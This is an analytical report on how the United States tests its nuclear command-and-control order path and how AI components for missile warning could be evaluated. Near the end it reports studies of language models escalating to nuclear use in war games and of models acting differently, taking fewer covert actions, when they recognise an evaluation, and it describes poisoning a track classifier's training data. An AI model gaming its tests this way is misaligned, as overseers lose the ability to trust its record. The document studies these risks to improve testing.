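3. *Decoding.* The crew works out what the message orders, usually with the help of message-processing software.
4. *Authentication.* The crew checks that the message is valid and comes from a proper authority.
5. *Unlocking.* Some weapons have a Permissive Action Link, a coded lock that keeps the weapon unusable until someone enters the right code.
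6. *Release.* The crew carries out the launch steps. In a simulated launch, the sequence stops before the missile's motor ignites.

The clock runs from the first step to the last. A crew that does everything correctly but exceeds the time limit has failed.

Strategic Command prefers what it calls holistic tests, which cover the whole path in one run. If feasible, every flight test should begin with "the transmission of an exercise EAM" (Emergency Action Message). When a holistic test isn't practical, the services may divide the mission into phases and score each one separately. They might do this if one missile carries several re-entry vehicles, a flight ended early, or part of the test has to take place on the ground.

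Phased tests are cheaper to repeat and show more clearly where a fault lies, but they can miss faults in how the parts work together. For example, the decoding software and the launch console might each pass their own tests even though the console rejects one kind of message that the software produces. Testers who gave the console a correct message by hand would miss the problem. Hayes worries that results from such partial tests may be unrealistic or even subjective. That seems too harsh on phased tests in general, but it is a good reason to run some whole-path tests after every significant change.

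### Twelve simulated launches a year

Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023) gives the fullest public description of these tests. The 120-page instruction, written to be consistent with SI 526-01, describes how they are done for the Minuteman III, the American land-based missile. The main exercise, the Simulated Electronic Launch–Minuteman, takes deployed missiles from ordinary alert to the signal that would ignite the first-stage motor. A squadron commander quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine called it "the most complete test of the operational capability of our ICBMs."

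The Air Force holds two exercises a year at different bases, each normally involving two launch control centres and six silos. About a week before maintenance teams start preparing the sites, crews send each silo a series of checks. These include an "Inhibit Test", which presumably checks the command that blocks a launch.

The teams then disconnect the test sites electrically from the rest of the squadron, replace the operational codes with test codes, and put safing pins in the missiles. They remove the re-entry system, which holds the warhead, from any silo where explosive devices will fire. Inspectors check the work and seal the launch tube with a signed and dated paper label. The missiles keep their normal target assignments, and Strategic Command coordinates the exercise messages.

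On the first test day, a crew aboard a Navy E-6B aircraft sends launch commands to half of the silos. On the second, crews in the underground control centres send them to the other half. The aircraft carries the Airborne Launch Control System, a backup in case an attack destroys the control centres. Eighth Air Force says the system's commands take a different route to the missile from those sent on the ground. A successful test of the ground route therefore shows little about whether the airborne route works.

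At two of the silos, small explosive devices disconnect the missile's cables and supports, while test equipment simulates the disconnection at the others. At least one silo door opens every other year, with a barrier to restrain it. Some silos may run on emergency power. The teams normally remove the battery that would power the guidance system in flight and use ground power instead.

The Air Force checks the rest of the sequence by flying missiles without nuclear warheads from Vandenberg in California. Kirtland Air Force Base reports that an airborne crew turns the keys for one such flight a year. The flights test real ignition and guidance, while the simulated launches test the silos that would be used in a war. Both are necessary because neither tests the whole path under the conditions of a real launch.

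Simulated launches can also expose problems with new equipment. Eighth Air Force says planners schedule them five years ahead, which lets engineers validate a change before fielding it. One simulated launch was the first operational test of an upgrade called ICU II, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. Bomber crews have comparable exercises, which the command describes as ["cradle to grave"](S22) tests.

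According to Air Force Global Strike Command, these cover everything that personnel would have to do if they used the weapons.

The simulated launches are less realistic in that nobody is surprised. The base learns of its selection about six months ahead, and every crew taking part rehearses at least one script on a trainer. Global Strike Command forbids maintenance done "solely to ensure a successful test". But if a missile fails one of the preliminary checks, technicians record the failure, repair the fault and repeat the check before the launch days. The launch-day results alone therefore show only how missiles perform soon after passing an inspection.

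Twelve launches a year are also too few to reveal a moderate decline quickly. If reliability fell from 95% to 85%, the Air Force would still see one failure or none in about 44% of years. SI 526-01 requires enough follow-on testing to detect a given drop from the previous year's reliability and accuracy figures, but the size of that drop is secret.

A monthly test called Olympic Play supplies many more results. Crews in each squadron send commands and queries to every silo on alert, without installing test equipment, and engineers decide whether any odd response would have prevented a launch. With about 400 missiles in service, the test could produce several thousand results a year. These results are good evidence about the electronics, but the test can't include a launch because the sites remain in their operational configuration.

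A simulated launch normally counts as a failure if a fault in the aircraft, control centre or silo would have prevented the launch. The exception is a failed UHF radio drawer, which counts as "successful with anomaly". The aircraft reaches the silos by UHF radio, so this rule could hide a failure of the airborne route. The Air Force may reason that a ground crew could still have launched the missile, or that its separate radio checks would catch the fault. Either would be a fair reason for not counting the fault against the missile, but the score would then be a poor guide to whether the airborne backup works.

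### Radio grades and message software

The separate radio checks are called Giant Ball. At least twice a month at each missile base, the airborne system sends a radio test to every silo and tries to reach every control centre by voice. If some silos in a squadron don't respond properly, the crew repeats the test for that squadron.

SI 526-01 grades the silos' UHF connectivity over the previous twelve months. Hayes reports that 99% is fully satisfactory and marked green, while anything below 96% is unacceptable and marked red. Yellow and orange cover most of the range in between. At a base with 150 silos, a score of 99% would mean that one or two silos failed to respond in a typical test, and 96% would mean that six did.

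The average does not show whether the same six silos fail every time or a different six fail in each test. If the same six fail, those sites need repairs. If the failures move from silo to silo, the cause might be the aircraft or something else that all the silos share, and the problem could become much worse in wartime. Global Strike Command also doesn't say, in its description of the procedure, whether a silo that responds only on the second attempt counts as connected.

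Hayes describes Giant Ball as a test of the whole communications chain under realistic conditions. Global Strike Command says more modestly that its purpose is to verify that the radios work. This seems closer to what the procedure can show, since nobody is jamming the signals or attacking the aircraft. Hayes is more convincing when he points out that the instruction does not explain how a drop from 99% to 96.5% should change the estimate of order-path reliability.

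The software that processes incoming orders changes about every six months. After each update, a test team runs it in a representative control centre with test messages, including live transmissions from an E-6B. The team checks the new functions and looks for unintended changes. Its final report is due within 14 days, compared with 60 for most other tests, because the Air Force wants to field the update quickly. The short deadline leaves little time to investigate an intermittent fault like the one at NORAD in 1980, though it isn't evidence of poor testing.

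### A probability that planners leave out

The instruction has war planners estimate how likely a weapon is to reach its target by multiplying four probabilities: that the weapon survives until launch, that it works, that it penetrates the enemy's defences, and that it does not hit terrain on the way. The second, *weapon system reliability* (WSR), is the probability that the warhead detonates at its designated point, leaving aside enemy action. Order-path reliability isn't one of the four. The services must report it to identify deficiencies and trends, but "it is not used for WSR calculations".

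Hayes illustrates the gap with invented figures. If a missile has a reliability of 0.90 and its crew has a 0.85 chance of receiving a valid order and acting on it, the combined probability is:

0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765.

The 0.765 is the chance that an order leads to a detonation at the target, again leaving aside enemy action. Hayes calls it the effective probability of weapon commitment, but the chance that the crew commits the weapon is 0.85. His main point still holds, because a planner who read 0.90 as the chance that an order would succeed would overestimate it by more than 13 percentage points.

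Engineers need separate measurements for the missile and the radio so they know which to repair. Planners may also allow for failed orders somewhere in the classified war plans. But unless someone combines the two figures, nobody knows how likely the whole system is to carry out an order.

Multiplying by 0.85 doesn't show whether the missiles would fail independently or together. Suppose 100 missiles each have an 85% chance of receiving and acting on an order. If their failures are independent, about 85 will launch, and nearly always between 75 and 95. If the other 15% is the chance that a transmitter they all depend on is out of action, either all 100 launch or none does. The average is 85 in both cases, but the second is a common-cause failure that could eliminate the whole response.

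The services also choose their own methods of calculating order-path reliability, subject to Strategic Command's approval. The method can greatly affect the result. If crews passed 19 of 20 tests in each of nine years and 15 of 20 in the tenth, reliability would be 93% using a cumulative average, 88% using a three-year moving average, and 75% using the latest year alone. Hayes reasonably objects that figures from different services may not be comparable.

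### What remains secret

Strategic Command has withheld the required number of tests, the statistical confidence they must provide, the size of decline that should cause concern, and the measured order-path reliability of every weapon in service. It also withheld some unclassified passages because, taken together, they might reveal classified relationships. Services that can't run enough tests can seek a waiver, but they must describe the added risk and the smallest decline they could still detect. Hayes does not report how often they seek waivers.

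The Air Force treats the results of Minuteman tests in much the same way. It may disclose that something went wrong in a simulated launch, but the details are subject to classification, and unclassified reports must not identify the cause or the failed component. Outsiders can therefore establish that the United States tests the order path extensively, but not whether it runs enough tests or whether the system passes them.

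### Carter's argument about wartime

Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary, made the best-known argument against summarising the order path in one number. It appears in his chapter of *Managing Nuclear Operations* (1987), which he edited with Steinbruner and Zraket. According to Hayes, Carter accepted that engineers could estimate a missile's reliability by testing missiles. But to estimate whether an order would get through during a nuclear war, he argued, they would have to guess which command posts survived, how explosions disturbed the upper atmosphere, how well radios resisted jamming, and what currents an electromagnetic pulse produced in the equipment.

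Small differences between these guesses can greatly change the result. Suppose a message has to pass through five stations. If each station has a 90% chance of surviving, the route has a 59% chance. If each has a 50% chance, the route has only a 3% chance. An analyst with no good reason to prefer one figure to the other could defend almost any answer between 3% and 59%.

Carter also argued that connectivity changes with time. Aircraft fly in and out of radio range, batteries run down, generators run out of fuel, and parts of the network may reconnect. For example, a link that works only for the first and last ten minutes of an hour has an average availability of 33%. An order sent five minutes into the hour gets through, but one sent at twenty minutes has to wait half an hour. Whether the second order counts as delivered depends on how long the crew and the president can wait.

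Carter's third point was that operators in a war would improvise to keep the system working, although strict procedures exist partly to stop them from improvising. Hayes concludes that nobody can fully test the wartime system in peacetime, because realistic improvisation would undermine the controls on unauthorised use. Testers could partly get around this by letting crews improvise on an isolated copy, but they still couldn't know which improvisations crews would attempt in a real war.

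The argument is old, but Harvey (2020), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, describes the system as fundamentally the one Carter wrote about, with some upgrading. Even if the argument is right, analysts can still draw some conclusions about wartime. According to Davis (2020), the most credible assessment in the mid-1980s was that the United States could certainly retaliate massively after a Soviet first strike, though the response might be less coherent and effective. Analysts could be fairly confident of that without estimating the probability that a particular crew would receive its order.

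A radio grade of 99% measures how often radios worked over the past year, and it is probably accurate. It would be a mistake to read it as a forecast for a nuclear war, as it would be with a commander's statement that he had never lost contact with his forces. Hayes therefore goes too far in claiming that Carter's assessment directly contradicts the precision of the grades.

Peacetime tests can still show that the codes match, that software from different contractors works together, and that a crew can finish its work within the time limit. They can also show that some equipment is less reliable than assumed, and a radio that often fails in a peacetime test is unlikely to do better during an attack. Peacetime reliability is therefore better treated as a rough upper limit on wartime reliability than as an estimate of it.

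### Cyber attack, jamming and nuclear effects

A nuclear-armed state would have to send its orders over a much smaller network after an attack. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes American nuclear command, control and communications as having a "thick line" for daily use and crises and a "thin line" of survivable communications to the president and senior commanders. Good performance on the thick line is weak evidence that the thin line would work, so testers have to switch off the usual routes and send orders over the links that would remain after an attack.

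Engineers can reproduce some of the physical effects of nuclear war without setting off a weapon. Every year, a contractor tests how well Minuteman sites resist electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can damage electronics. The test equipment can simulate an explosion high in the atmosphere, one near a neighbouring site, or a direct attack. Engineers use the results to check new equipment and predict how the sites' protection will deteriorate. But the sites are isolated during the test, so it doesn't show whether the whole network could deliver an order after a pulse.

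Around 2015, the Air Force spent six months evaluating its Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, which provide jam-resistant military communications. The U.S. Air Force's *AF conducts massive protected MILSATCOM test* reports more than 250 tests, including software uploads and a cyber security assessment. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a mobile control centre showed it could run the satellites, and specialists posing as hackers probed the network. The team also ran the first tests of the satellites' nuller, which reduces reception from a jammer's direction, and of scintillation, the flickering of a radio signal passing through disturbed air high in the atmosphere. Nuclear explosions can cause severe scintillation, which testers presumably had to imitate by distorting the signal.

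This was a serious evaluation that covered three of the most important threats. However, the public accounts come mainly from Air Force officials and describe what the testers did much more fully than what failed. They omit how many of the hackers' attempts succeeded and how much jamming the satellites could withstand.

Other exercises test plans more than equipment. In Strategic Command's exercise Aurora Pulse, participants spent two days working through scenarios in which an enemy contested the radio spectrum. An American general said the goal was to learn ["what, and who, to ask"](S13) about operations in the spectrum.

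U.S. Strategic Command describes this as a way of finding gaps in procedures. It can't show whether a particular message would get through jamming.

The Federation of American Scientists' *USAF Seeks “Resilient” Nuclear Command and Control* reports that the Air Force's 2014 instruction on nuclear command and control scarcely mentioned electromagnetic pulse or cyber threats, while its replacement emphasised both. Replacing old equipment may help, but Borja warns in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* that modernisation will bring new components, and potentially new vulnerabilities, into the American missile force. Matteucci describes a growing range of threats to NC3 that fall below the usual threshold of armed conflict, so an intruder might alter equipment in peacetime, years before anyone sends an order through it.

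Hayes suggests measuring order-path reliability separately for normal operation, for an intrusion that defenders have blocked, and for a network that is already degraded. He would also measure delays, lost data and the time taken to switch to a backup. This seems better than a single percentage, and it partly answers Carter, because each figure would come with the conditions under which it held. The tests would still need to combine those conditions, because an order might get through despite jamming, a lost satellite or a late message separately, but fail when all three happened together.

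### What an automated order path would need

These measurements mainly concern positive control. Order-path reliability is the chance that crews act on a valid order, so a machine that launched on any message could score 100%. It would probably score higher than human crews, who sometimes take too long to decode a message or stop to question it. Replacing a crew with such a machine would improve the reported figure but remove the safeguard of a crew that can question a message.

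The scoring of simulated launches is similarly limited, because it counts only faults that would prevent a launch as failures. A fault that made an improper launch easier wouldn't count, although the Air Force's separate nuclear safety rules should require an investigation. An automated order path would need its own score for negative control, based on trials in which the correct result is no launch.

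| Message | How testers could produce it | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid order | Use an expired code, replay an old order, or copy the format without a valid code | The system rejects it and alerts an officer |
| Corrupted order | Change or drop characters at every point on the route, or join parts of two messages | The system rejects it and waits for a clean copy |
| Simulated order | Send an exercise message to an isolated copy that holds operational-type codes | The system records it but starts no launch step |
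| Cancelled order | Send a valid order, then a valid stop order at each later stage | The system stops and returns to a safe state |

Existing simulated launches don't test whether an operational system would reject an order it should not carry out. For safety, technicians replace the operational codes with test codes, so the exercise shows only that a test system carries out a test order. Testers couldn't responsibly try sending improper orders to a live missile, but the Air Force has a working control centre and silo electronics for tests at Hill Air Force Base in Utah. Engineers could use a similar facility, with no missile and no connection to the operational network, to send the machine such orders.

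A receiver that stays silent after a bad message may have rejected it correctly or may be broken, so testers would have to follow each bad message with a good one and confirm that the system responds. They should also mix good and bad messages unpredictably, sometimes sending a damaged order just before a valid one. If a bad message causes the system to ignore the next valid order, the system has preserved negative control at the expense of positive control.

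Stop orders need as much testing as launch orders. The U.S. Department of Defense requires its nuclear command system to ensure the authorised "employment and termination" of nuclear operations under all threats and scenarios. A stop order must therefore get through the same jamming and damage as a launch order. It also needs authentication, or an enemy could keep the whole force from launching by forging one, but each extra check takes time. Testers should send stop orders over the backup routes, interrupt them partway, and check what the system does if a site receives the launch order but not the stop order.

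The most important thing to measure is how late a stop order can be sent and still work. By General Korobushin's figures for the Soviet system, an order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites and the missiles needed another 60 seconds to get ready. If a stop order travelled at the same speed and took effect immediately, it would have to leave Moscow within a minute of the launch order. An officer who took 40 seconds to notice a mistaken launch order and decide to intervene would have 20 seconds left to authenticate and send the stop order.

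## Testing components that learn from data

Software that has learned to recognise an attack is harder to test than the order path. Testers have no written rules to check, and they cannot try the software on a real nuclear attack. They have to judge it by its results on examples, so a badly chosen set can make a dangerous program look safe.

### What the Pentagon has asked for and what it uses

The clearest public plan for machine-learning software that would track missiles is a request to industry from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, with responses due by 24 September 2026. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the software would combine video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture. It would have to distinguish objects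 that fly close together, which existing tools struggle to do, and show results within five seconds of receiving the data. Each alert would carry a confidence score and could go to an analyst, to a person supervising an automated process, or directly into automated command-and-control software.

The Defense Innovation Unit has so far only requested this software, and the reported requirements don't mention NC3. They are still a useful guide to what a tester would need to ask. An alert could advise an analyst or trigger another machine, and a test for one use wouldn't cover the other. The request gives figures for speed and data volume, but for accuracy it reportedly requires only "significant" improvements over existing systems, which a company could achieve by doing better on easy cases. The unit also wants the software to find patterns that human analysts could not. If it does, analysts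 may have no quick way to tell whether those patterns are real.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* reports that the unit had asked in February for cheap sensors that can distinguish decoys from real missiles, and that it plans to demonstrate them in orbit within two years. Strategic Command's plans are at an earlier stage. It has invited companies and universities to sign research agreements on NC3, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*. A procurement site's summary of U.S. Strategic Command's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA) Opportunity* (2026) lists AI among the subjects.

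Network defence seems to be further along. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judged that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, but said work on NC3 cyber security continued. They described planning and intelligence analysis as much higher priorities, and said the Pentagon had used AI for both in its operations in Iran. Those operations were conventional, so they don't show that AI helps to write nuclear war plans.

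A program that defends a network by blocking suspicious traffic could also block a launch order. Many such programs learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything different, and traffic in the first minutes of a nuclear war would be extremely abnormal. Testers would therefore have to send wartime messages through an isolated copy of the network, over damaged routes and in sudden bursts, and count how many valid orders the program delayed.

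Some writers think that AI has already gone further. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former US arms-control officials, says AI is starting to creep into command, control and early warning. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues from contracts and commanders' statements that AI is entering systems meant to predict a launch before it happens. Contracts are good evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but they don't show which systems are in use. Neither account identifies a learned component that American missile warning now relies on, although a secret one could exist.

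### Choosing the conditions and the examples

Consider a program that sorts missile tracks. A track is a series of measurements of one moving object, such as its position, speed and brightness. The program gives each track a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. The figures in this example are invented.

Testers begin by defining the conditions in which the program is supposed to work, including the sensors, seasons, missile types and amount of jamming. There are soon more combinations of these than the data can cover. Four seasons, ten missile types, five sets of working sensors and three levels of jamming make 600 combinations. If the testers have recordings of 1,000 launches, they have an average of fewer than two per combination, and most of the recordings will probably come from clear conditions with every sensor working.

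The list also can't include conditions that nobody thought of. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force, says AI models in service are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data and to behave in unexpected ways. Testers should therefore check what the program does outside its intended conditions. Ideally, the program would report that it doesn't recognise the track and leave the judgement to someone else.

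Testers next set aside examples that the developers never use for training. This is difficult because tracks from the same launch closely resemble each other. Suppose engineers cut recordings of 50 launches into 200 short tracks per launch. If they divide the 10,000 tracks at random, the program will have trained on near-copies of the tracks in its test. Testers should therefore hold back whole launches, and preferably whole missile types and whole years.

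Testers should also count launches, not tracks, when they apply the 3/n rule. The 10,000 held-back tracks come from only 50 independent launches, so even if the program recognised every track, the rule would support an upper limit of about 6% on the share of missiles it misses. Counting tracks would wrongly lower that limit to 0.03%.

Held-back data also become a less reliable test with repeated use. Each time developers see a test score and adjust the program to improve it, they learn a little about the test, and after enough attempts the program may fit those particular examples. The National Academies describe a developer on Project Maven, a Pentagon image-recognition programme, whose tools cut the time to evaluate a model against withheld data from months to hours. Faster evaluation makes it far easier to find mistakes early, but it also lets developers make a test set unreliable within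 a week. A warning program would need at least one final test set on which it had never been scored during development.

### False alarms, missed attacks and stated confidence

The testers now run the program on 1,000 missile tracks and 100,000 harmless ones, and compare the results at three thresholds. In service, the sensors would produce about 1,000 harmless tracks a day.

| Alert threshold | Missile tracks missed | False alarms in the test | False alarms expected in service |
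|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 of 1,000 | 400 of 100,000 | Four a day |
| 0.90 | 20 of 1,000 | 30 of 100,000 | One about every three days |
| 0.99 | 80 of 1,000 | 0 of 100,000 | Possibly none, but the test can't rule out one every 33 days |

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce several false alarms a year when a system processes about 1,000 tracks a day. If the highest threshold produces no false alarms on 100,000 harmless tracks, the test supports an upper limit of three per 100,000, or 11 a year. To support a claim of at most one in ten years, testers would need about 11 million harmless tracks without a false alarm, which is 30 years of data at this rate.

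Choosing a threshold means trading positive control against negative control. Engineers can show officials the consequences of each setting, but they can't derive the right one from the data. They also need to fix the threshold before the final test, because if they try many settings on the same tracks and report the best, some of the apparent improvement will be due to luck.

Testers also need separate miss rates for each missile type and each simulated attack, because the average can be misleading. A program that misses eight missiles at random in an attack by 100 will still report a very large attack. A program that misses every missile of one new type could also have an average miss rate of 8%, but an enemy could attack with that type alone and cause no alert.

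A confidence score needs its own test. Testers collect all the tracks that the program scored at about 90% and check whether about 90% of them really were missiles. A program that passes this test is *calibrated*, but only for the mixture of tracks in the test. Suppose half of the test tracks were missiles. In service, perhaps one track in 10,000 would be. For a track that the program scored at 90%, the odds of a missile would then be:

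9 × (1 ÷ 9,999) ≈ 0.0009, or less than one chance in 1,000.

The score would be accurate only if missiles were common. As with any alarm, correcting it requires an estimate of how likely an attack is, and an officer who sees "90%" on a screen is unlikely to make that correction in their head.

Very high confidence scores are the hardest to check. Testers need about 3,000 near-certain reports with no mistakes to support a claim that such reports are wrong at most once in 1,000 times. Good calibration on familiar tracks is also weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones. A program that has learned only two categories may assign an unfamiliar object to one of them with high confidence.

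### Decoys and unfamiliar missiles

The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes adversarial testing, in which a team deliberately tries to make the system fail. For the track classifier, the team would try to disguise missiles as harmless objects and harmless objects as missiles. An enemy would usually want its missiles to look harmless. But a third country might fake an attack to start a war between two others, and an enemy could use repeated false alarms to persuade officers to ignore the system.

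The team should also try to corrupt the training data. An intruder could add a few hundred tracks with an unusual flicker, all labelled harmless, to teach the program to ignore missiles with that flicker. The program would still pass an ordinary accuracy test, because none of the tracks held back for testing would have the flicker. To find the fault, testers would have to check where the training data came from and who had changed it. An official from the Pentagon's operational test office suggested to the National Academies' committee that the military might keep a protected reserve of training data to rebuild models from after an attack.

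A cheaper test of unfamiliar inputs is to leave one known missile type out of the training data and then test the program on it. Repeating this for each type shows whether the program tends to recognise new missiles, report them as unknown or confidently call them harmless. The results probably overstate how well the program would handle a missile that an enemy has kept secret, since a missile already in the files is likely to have more in common with the others. An enemy with a good decoy also has a strong reason to hide it until a war.

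For some dangers, a simple safeguard may be easier to test than the learned program. In slides on the Pentagon's AI testing guidebook, CSIAC (2025), a defence department information centre for cyber security, recommends using a separate program to monitor a model while it runs. Such a monitor could reject a track that changed speed in a physically impossible way. Its simplicity would also make it suitable for formal verification, but it wouldn't catch a realistic decoy.

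### Running without authority, and testing again

A program that does well in these tests could run beside the existing warning system without any authority. Engineers would study each case where the two disagreed. According to the National Academies, some makers of self-driving cars use a similar method, recording data when the software and the driver disagree.

Such a trial can reveal false alarms, but it can reveal missed attacks only if an attack occurs during the trial. It also cannot reveal mistakes that both systems make, and there may be many of these if engineers used the old system's judgements to label the training data. Finally, the trial cannot show how officers would treat the program's alerts once decisions depended on them, or whether automation bias would lead them to accept too many.

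If the program enters service, engineers will want to retrain it as missiles and sensors change. The National Academies agreed with the Pentagon's operational test office that any substantial update to AI that could lead to lethal effects should undergo operational testing before fielding. They suggested that a realistic simulation could make these tests quick, and they expected that later versions would usually need less testing than early ones.

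That expectation is reasonable for many systems, but average accuracy can improve even when an update introduces new faults. Suppose the old version made 100 errors on the test set. The new version corrects 50 of them but gets 30 tracks wrong that the old one got right. It now makes 80 errors, but if the 30 new ones all involve one type of submarine-launched missile, the update has made the warning system worse where warning time is shortest. Testers should therefore compare the two versions track by track. They should also retest when only the program's surroundings have changed, as Directive 3000.09 already calls for with autonomous weapons.

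### No recordings of a nuclear war

Components that learn to detect a nuclear missile attack have huge numbers of harmless tracks to learn from, but none from a real attack. The only nuclear weapons used in war were two bombs that American aircraft dropped in August 1945, long before missile-warning satellites existed. Every "attack" in the training or test data therefore has to be something else that engineers think is similar.

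| Source | What it can stand in for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Missile tests | The brightness, stages and flight path of real missiles | Launches from wartime sites, and hundreds at once |
| Space launches | Many real rocket motors, and harmless launches that should cause no alarm | Warheads, decoys and attack trajectories |
| Missile attacks in conventional wars | Several missiles, interceptors and pieces of debris in the same sky | An intercontinental attack and nuclear explosions |
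| Old atmospheric nuclear tests | Some effects of explosions on radar and radio | Modern sensors, and many explosions close together |
| Synthetic data | Any combination that engineers can describe | Whatever the engineers got wrong or didn't think of |

Countries usually test long-range missiles from a few known ranges, so a program trained on real launches might learn to recognise the test range and ignore the missile's motor. It would do very well on launches held back from training, which came from the same ranges, but could miss a launch from a wartime silo. Testers can check for this by changing only the position of a recorded launch and seeing whether the program's score falls.

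Synthetic data can fill many gaps, and the National Academies recommended that the Air Force invest in it for cases where real data are scarce or too hard to collect. But a program trained on simulated attacks may learn peculiarities of the simulator, so testers should use a different simulator to test it. They should also check whether a program trained only on synthetic launches can recognise real ones. If it can't recognise a single real missile test, its results on a simulated war deserve little trust. Success would be evidence that the simulator represents single launches well, but not that it represents a mass attack well.

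This shortage is worse for software that gives advice. Investigators can usually find out later whether a track was a missile. But there is no agreed record of the right advice for a president during a nuclear attack, so testers would have no correct answers to compare the software's advice with.

### What has changed since 2023

In 2023 a National Academies committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for acquiring, testing and maintaining AI. It also found that the Pentagon's operational test office had published no formal department-wide guidance on testing AI, and that the line between developmental and operational testing was unclear for AI systems. An official from that office told the committee that the department was "not where we need to be" on machine learning.

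The finding about guidance is out of date. In December 2024 the operational test office issued Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The separate office for developmental testing published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) two months later, and a guidebook on autonomous systems in September 2025. The Pentagon has made progress in telling programmes how to test AI, but the operational test office has had less capacity to check whether they follow the advice since the staff cuts of May 2025.

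The line between developmental and operational testing may matter less now that the Pentagon's advisers treat testing as a continuing process. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) recommends testing continually from the beginning of a system's life. This suits software that changes often, but it carries a risk for NC3. Operational testing is partly a check by people who didn't build the system, and that independence could weaken if developers and testers work together throughout.

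Even with this guidance, many AI components remain difficult to test comprehensively. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges this difficulty and notes that the tools for assessing these components are still emerging. New guidebooks also don't show that the Air Force now has the repeatable process it lacked in 2023.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

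Much of the public worry about AI and nuclear weapons comes from war games played by large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text. In the best-known recent example, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

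In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words without numbers. Neither model saw the other's choice before making its own. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was an accident.

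At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. A few of the paper's footnotes describe these two as GPT-5.2's own choices, but the main text clearly attributes them to accidents. Payne counts these accidents in the total for all-out war, so the total for tactical nuclear use may include accidents too.

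The models never chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering. Their most accommodating move was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of their choices.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and won none of its games against other models. In games with a time limit, it used them every time and won six of its eight games against other models. Payne reasonably concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may not be in another, so safety tests should vary the time pressure. But the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the results can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

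Only 21 games were played, but if they were independent, a true rate much below three-quarters would be hard to reconcile with the 95% result. The rules of the game are a bigger reason for caution. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side with enough territory won outright, so a player that learned to escalate was partly learning the scoring system. The instructions also encouraged urgency in some scenarios, for example by warning that an opportunity might not come again, and described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk.

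Payne responds to the charge that the Cold War setting steered the models by pointing out that they behaved very differently under the same instructions. This is good evidence that differences between the models affected their behavior, but it doesn't show how much the rules contributed to the nuclear use they had in common. The tournament had no human players for comparison, and people playing the same game for territory, with no real cities at risk, might also have used nuclear weapons often. Payne also acknowledged that the models were due to be replaced by newer versions.

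The simulations test strategic choices by language models, not a launch system. The models read an account of the crisis and selected an action from a list. They didn't have to tell a missile from sunlight on clouds, authenticate an order, or respond to a stop command. A system that did all of this perfectly could still be connected to a language model that gives reckless advice. A launch system with no language model could also fail in ways the simulations would not reveal. Payne says no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. In War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, the head of the agency that maintains American warheads likewise distinguishes AI that helps to design them from decisions on their use, which belong to the president alone.

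The results are more relevant to software that drafts options for commanders. Testers could borrow the method and describe the same crisis to such software several times, with and without a deadline, and from each side's point of view. If a change in wording made the recommended options much more violent, testers would have found a serious fault without needing to know the best answer. The game would need different scoring, though, and human experts would have to play it under the same conditions.

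### When a model recognises the test

Tests of language models have a further weakness, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the AI-testing group Apollo Research, looked for covert actions such as secretly breaking rules. The models often mentioned in their written reasoning that the situation might be an evaluation, and they took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated.

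A clean test record is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real service if the model can distinguish trials from service. In that case, 3,000 clean trials may show only how it behaves in trials, and another 3,000 of the same kind won't resolve that uncertainty.

Nuclear exercises make the problem worse. After a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live screens in 1979, the obvious lesson was to mark exercise data clearly and keep it separate from live data. But a language model that can read the marks can use them to distinguish an exercise from a real attack. Testers could remove the marks if they ran the model on a copy of the system that isn't connected to the live one. They would still have to make the data convincing, and a crisis that begins without warning on a quiet day may look like an exercise.

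A track classifier may respond to accidental differences between simulated and recorded data, such as noise that is too regular, and so perform better in the test than in service, though there is no good reason to think it recognises tests in this sense. A useful check for either kind of software is whether another program can learn to tell the test inputs from real ones. If it can, the system under test might be able to as well.

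### Assessing AI before it enters NC3

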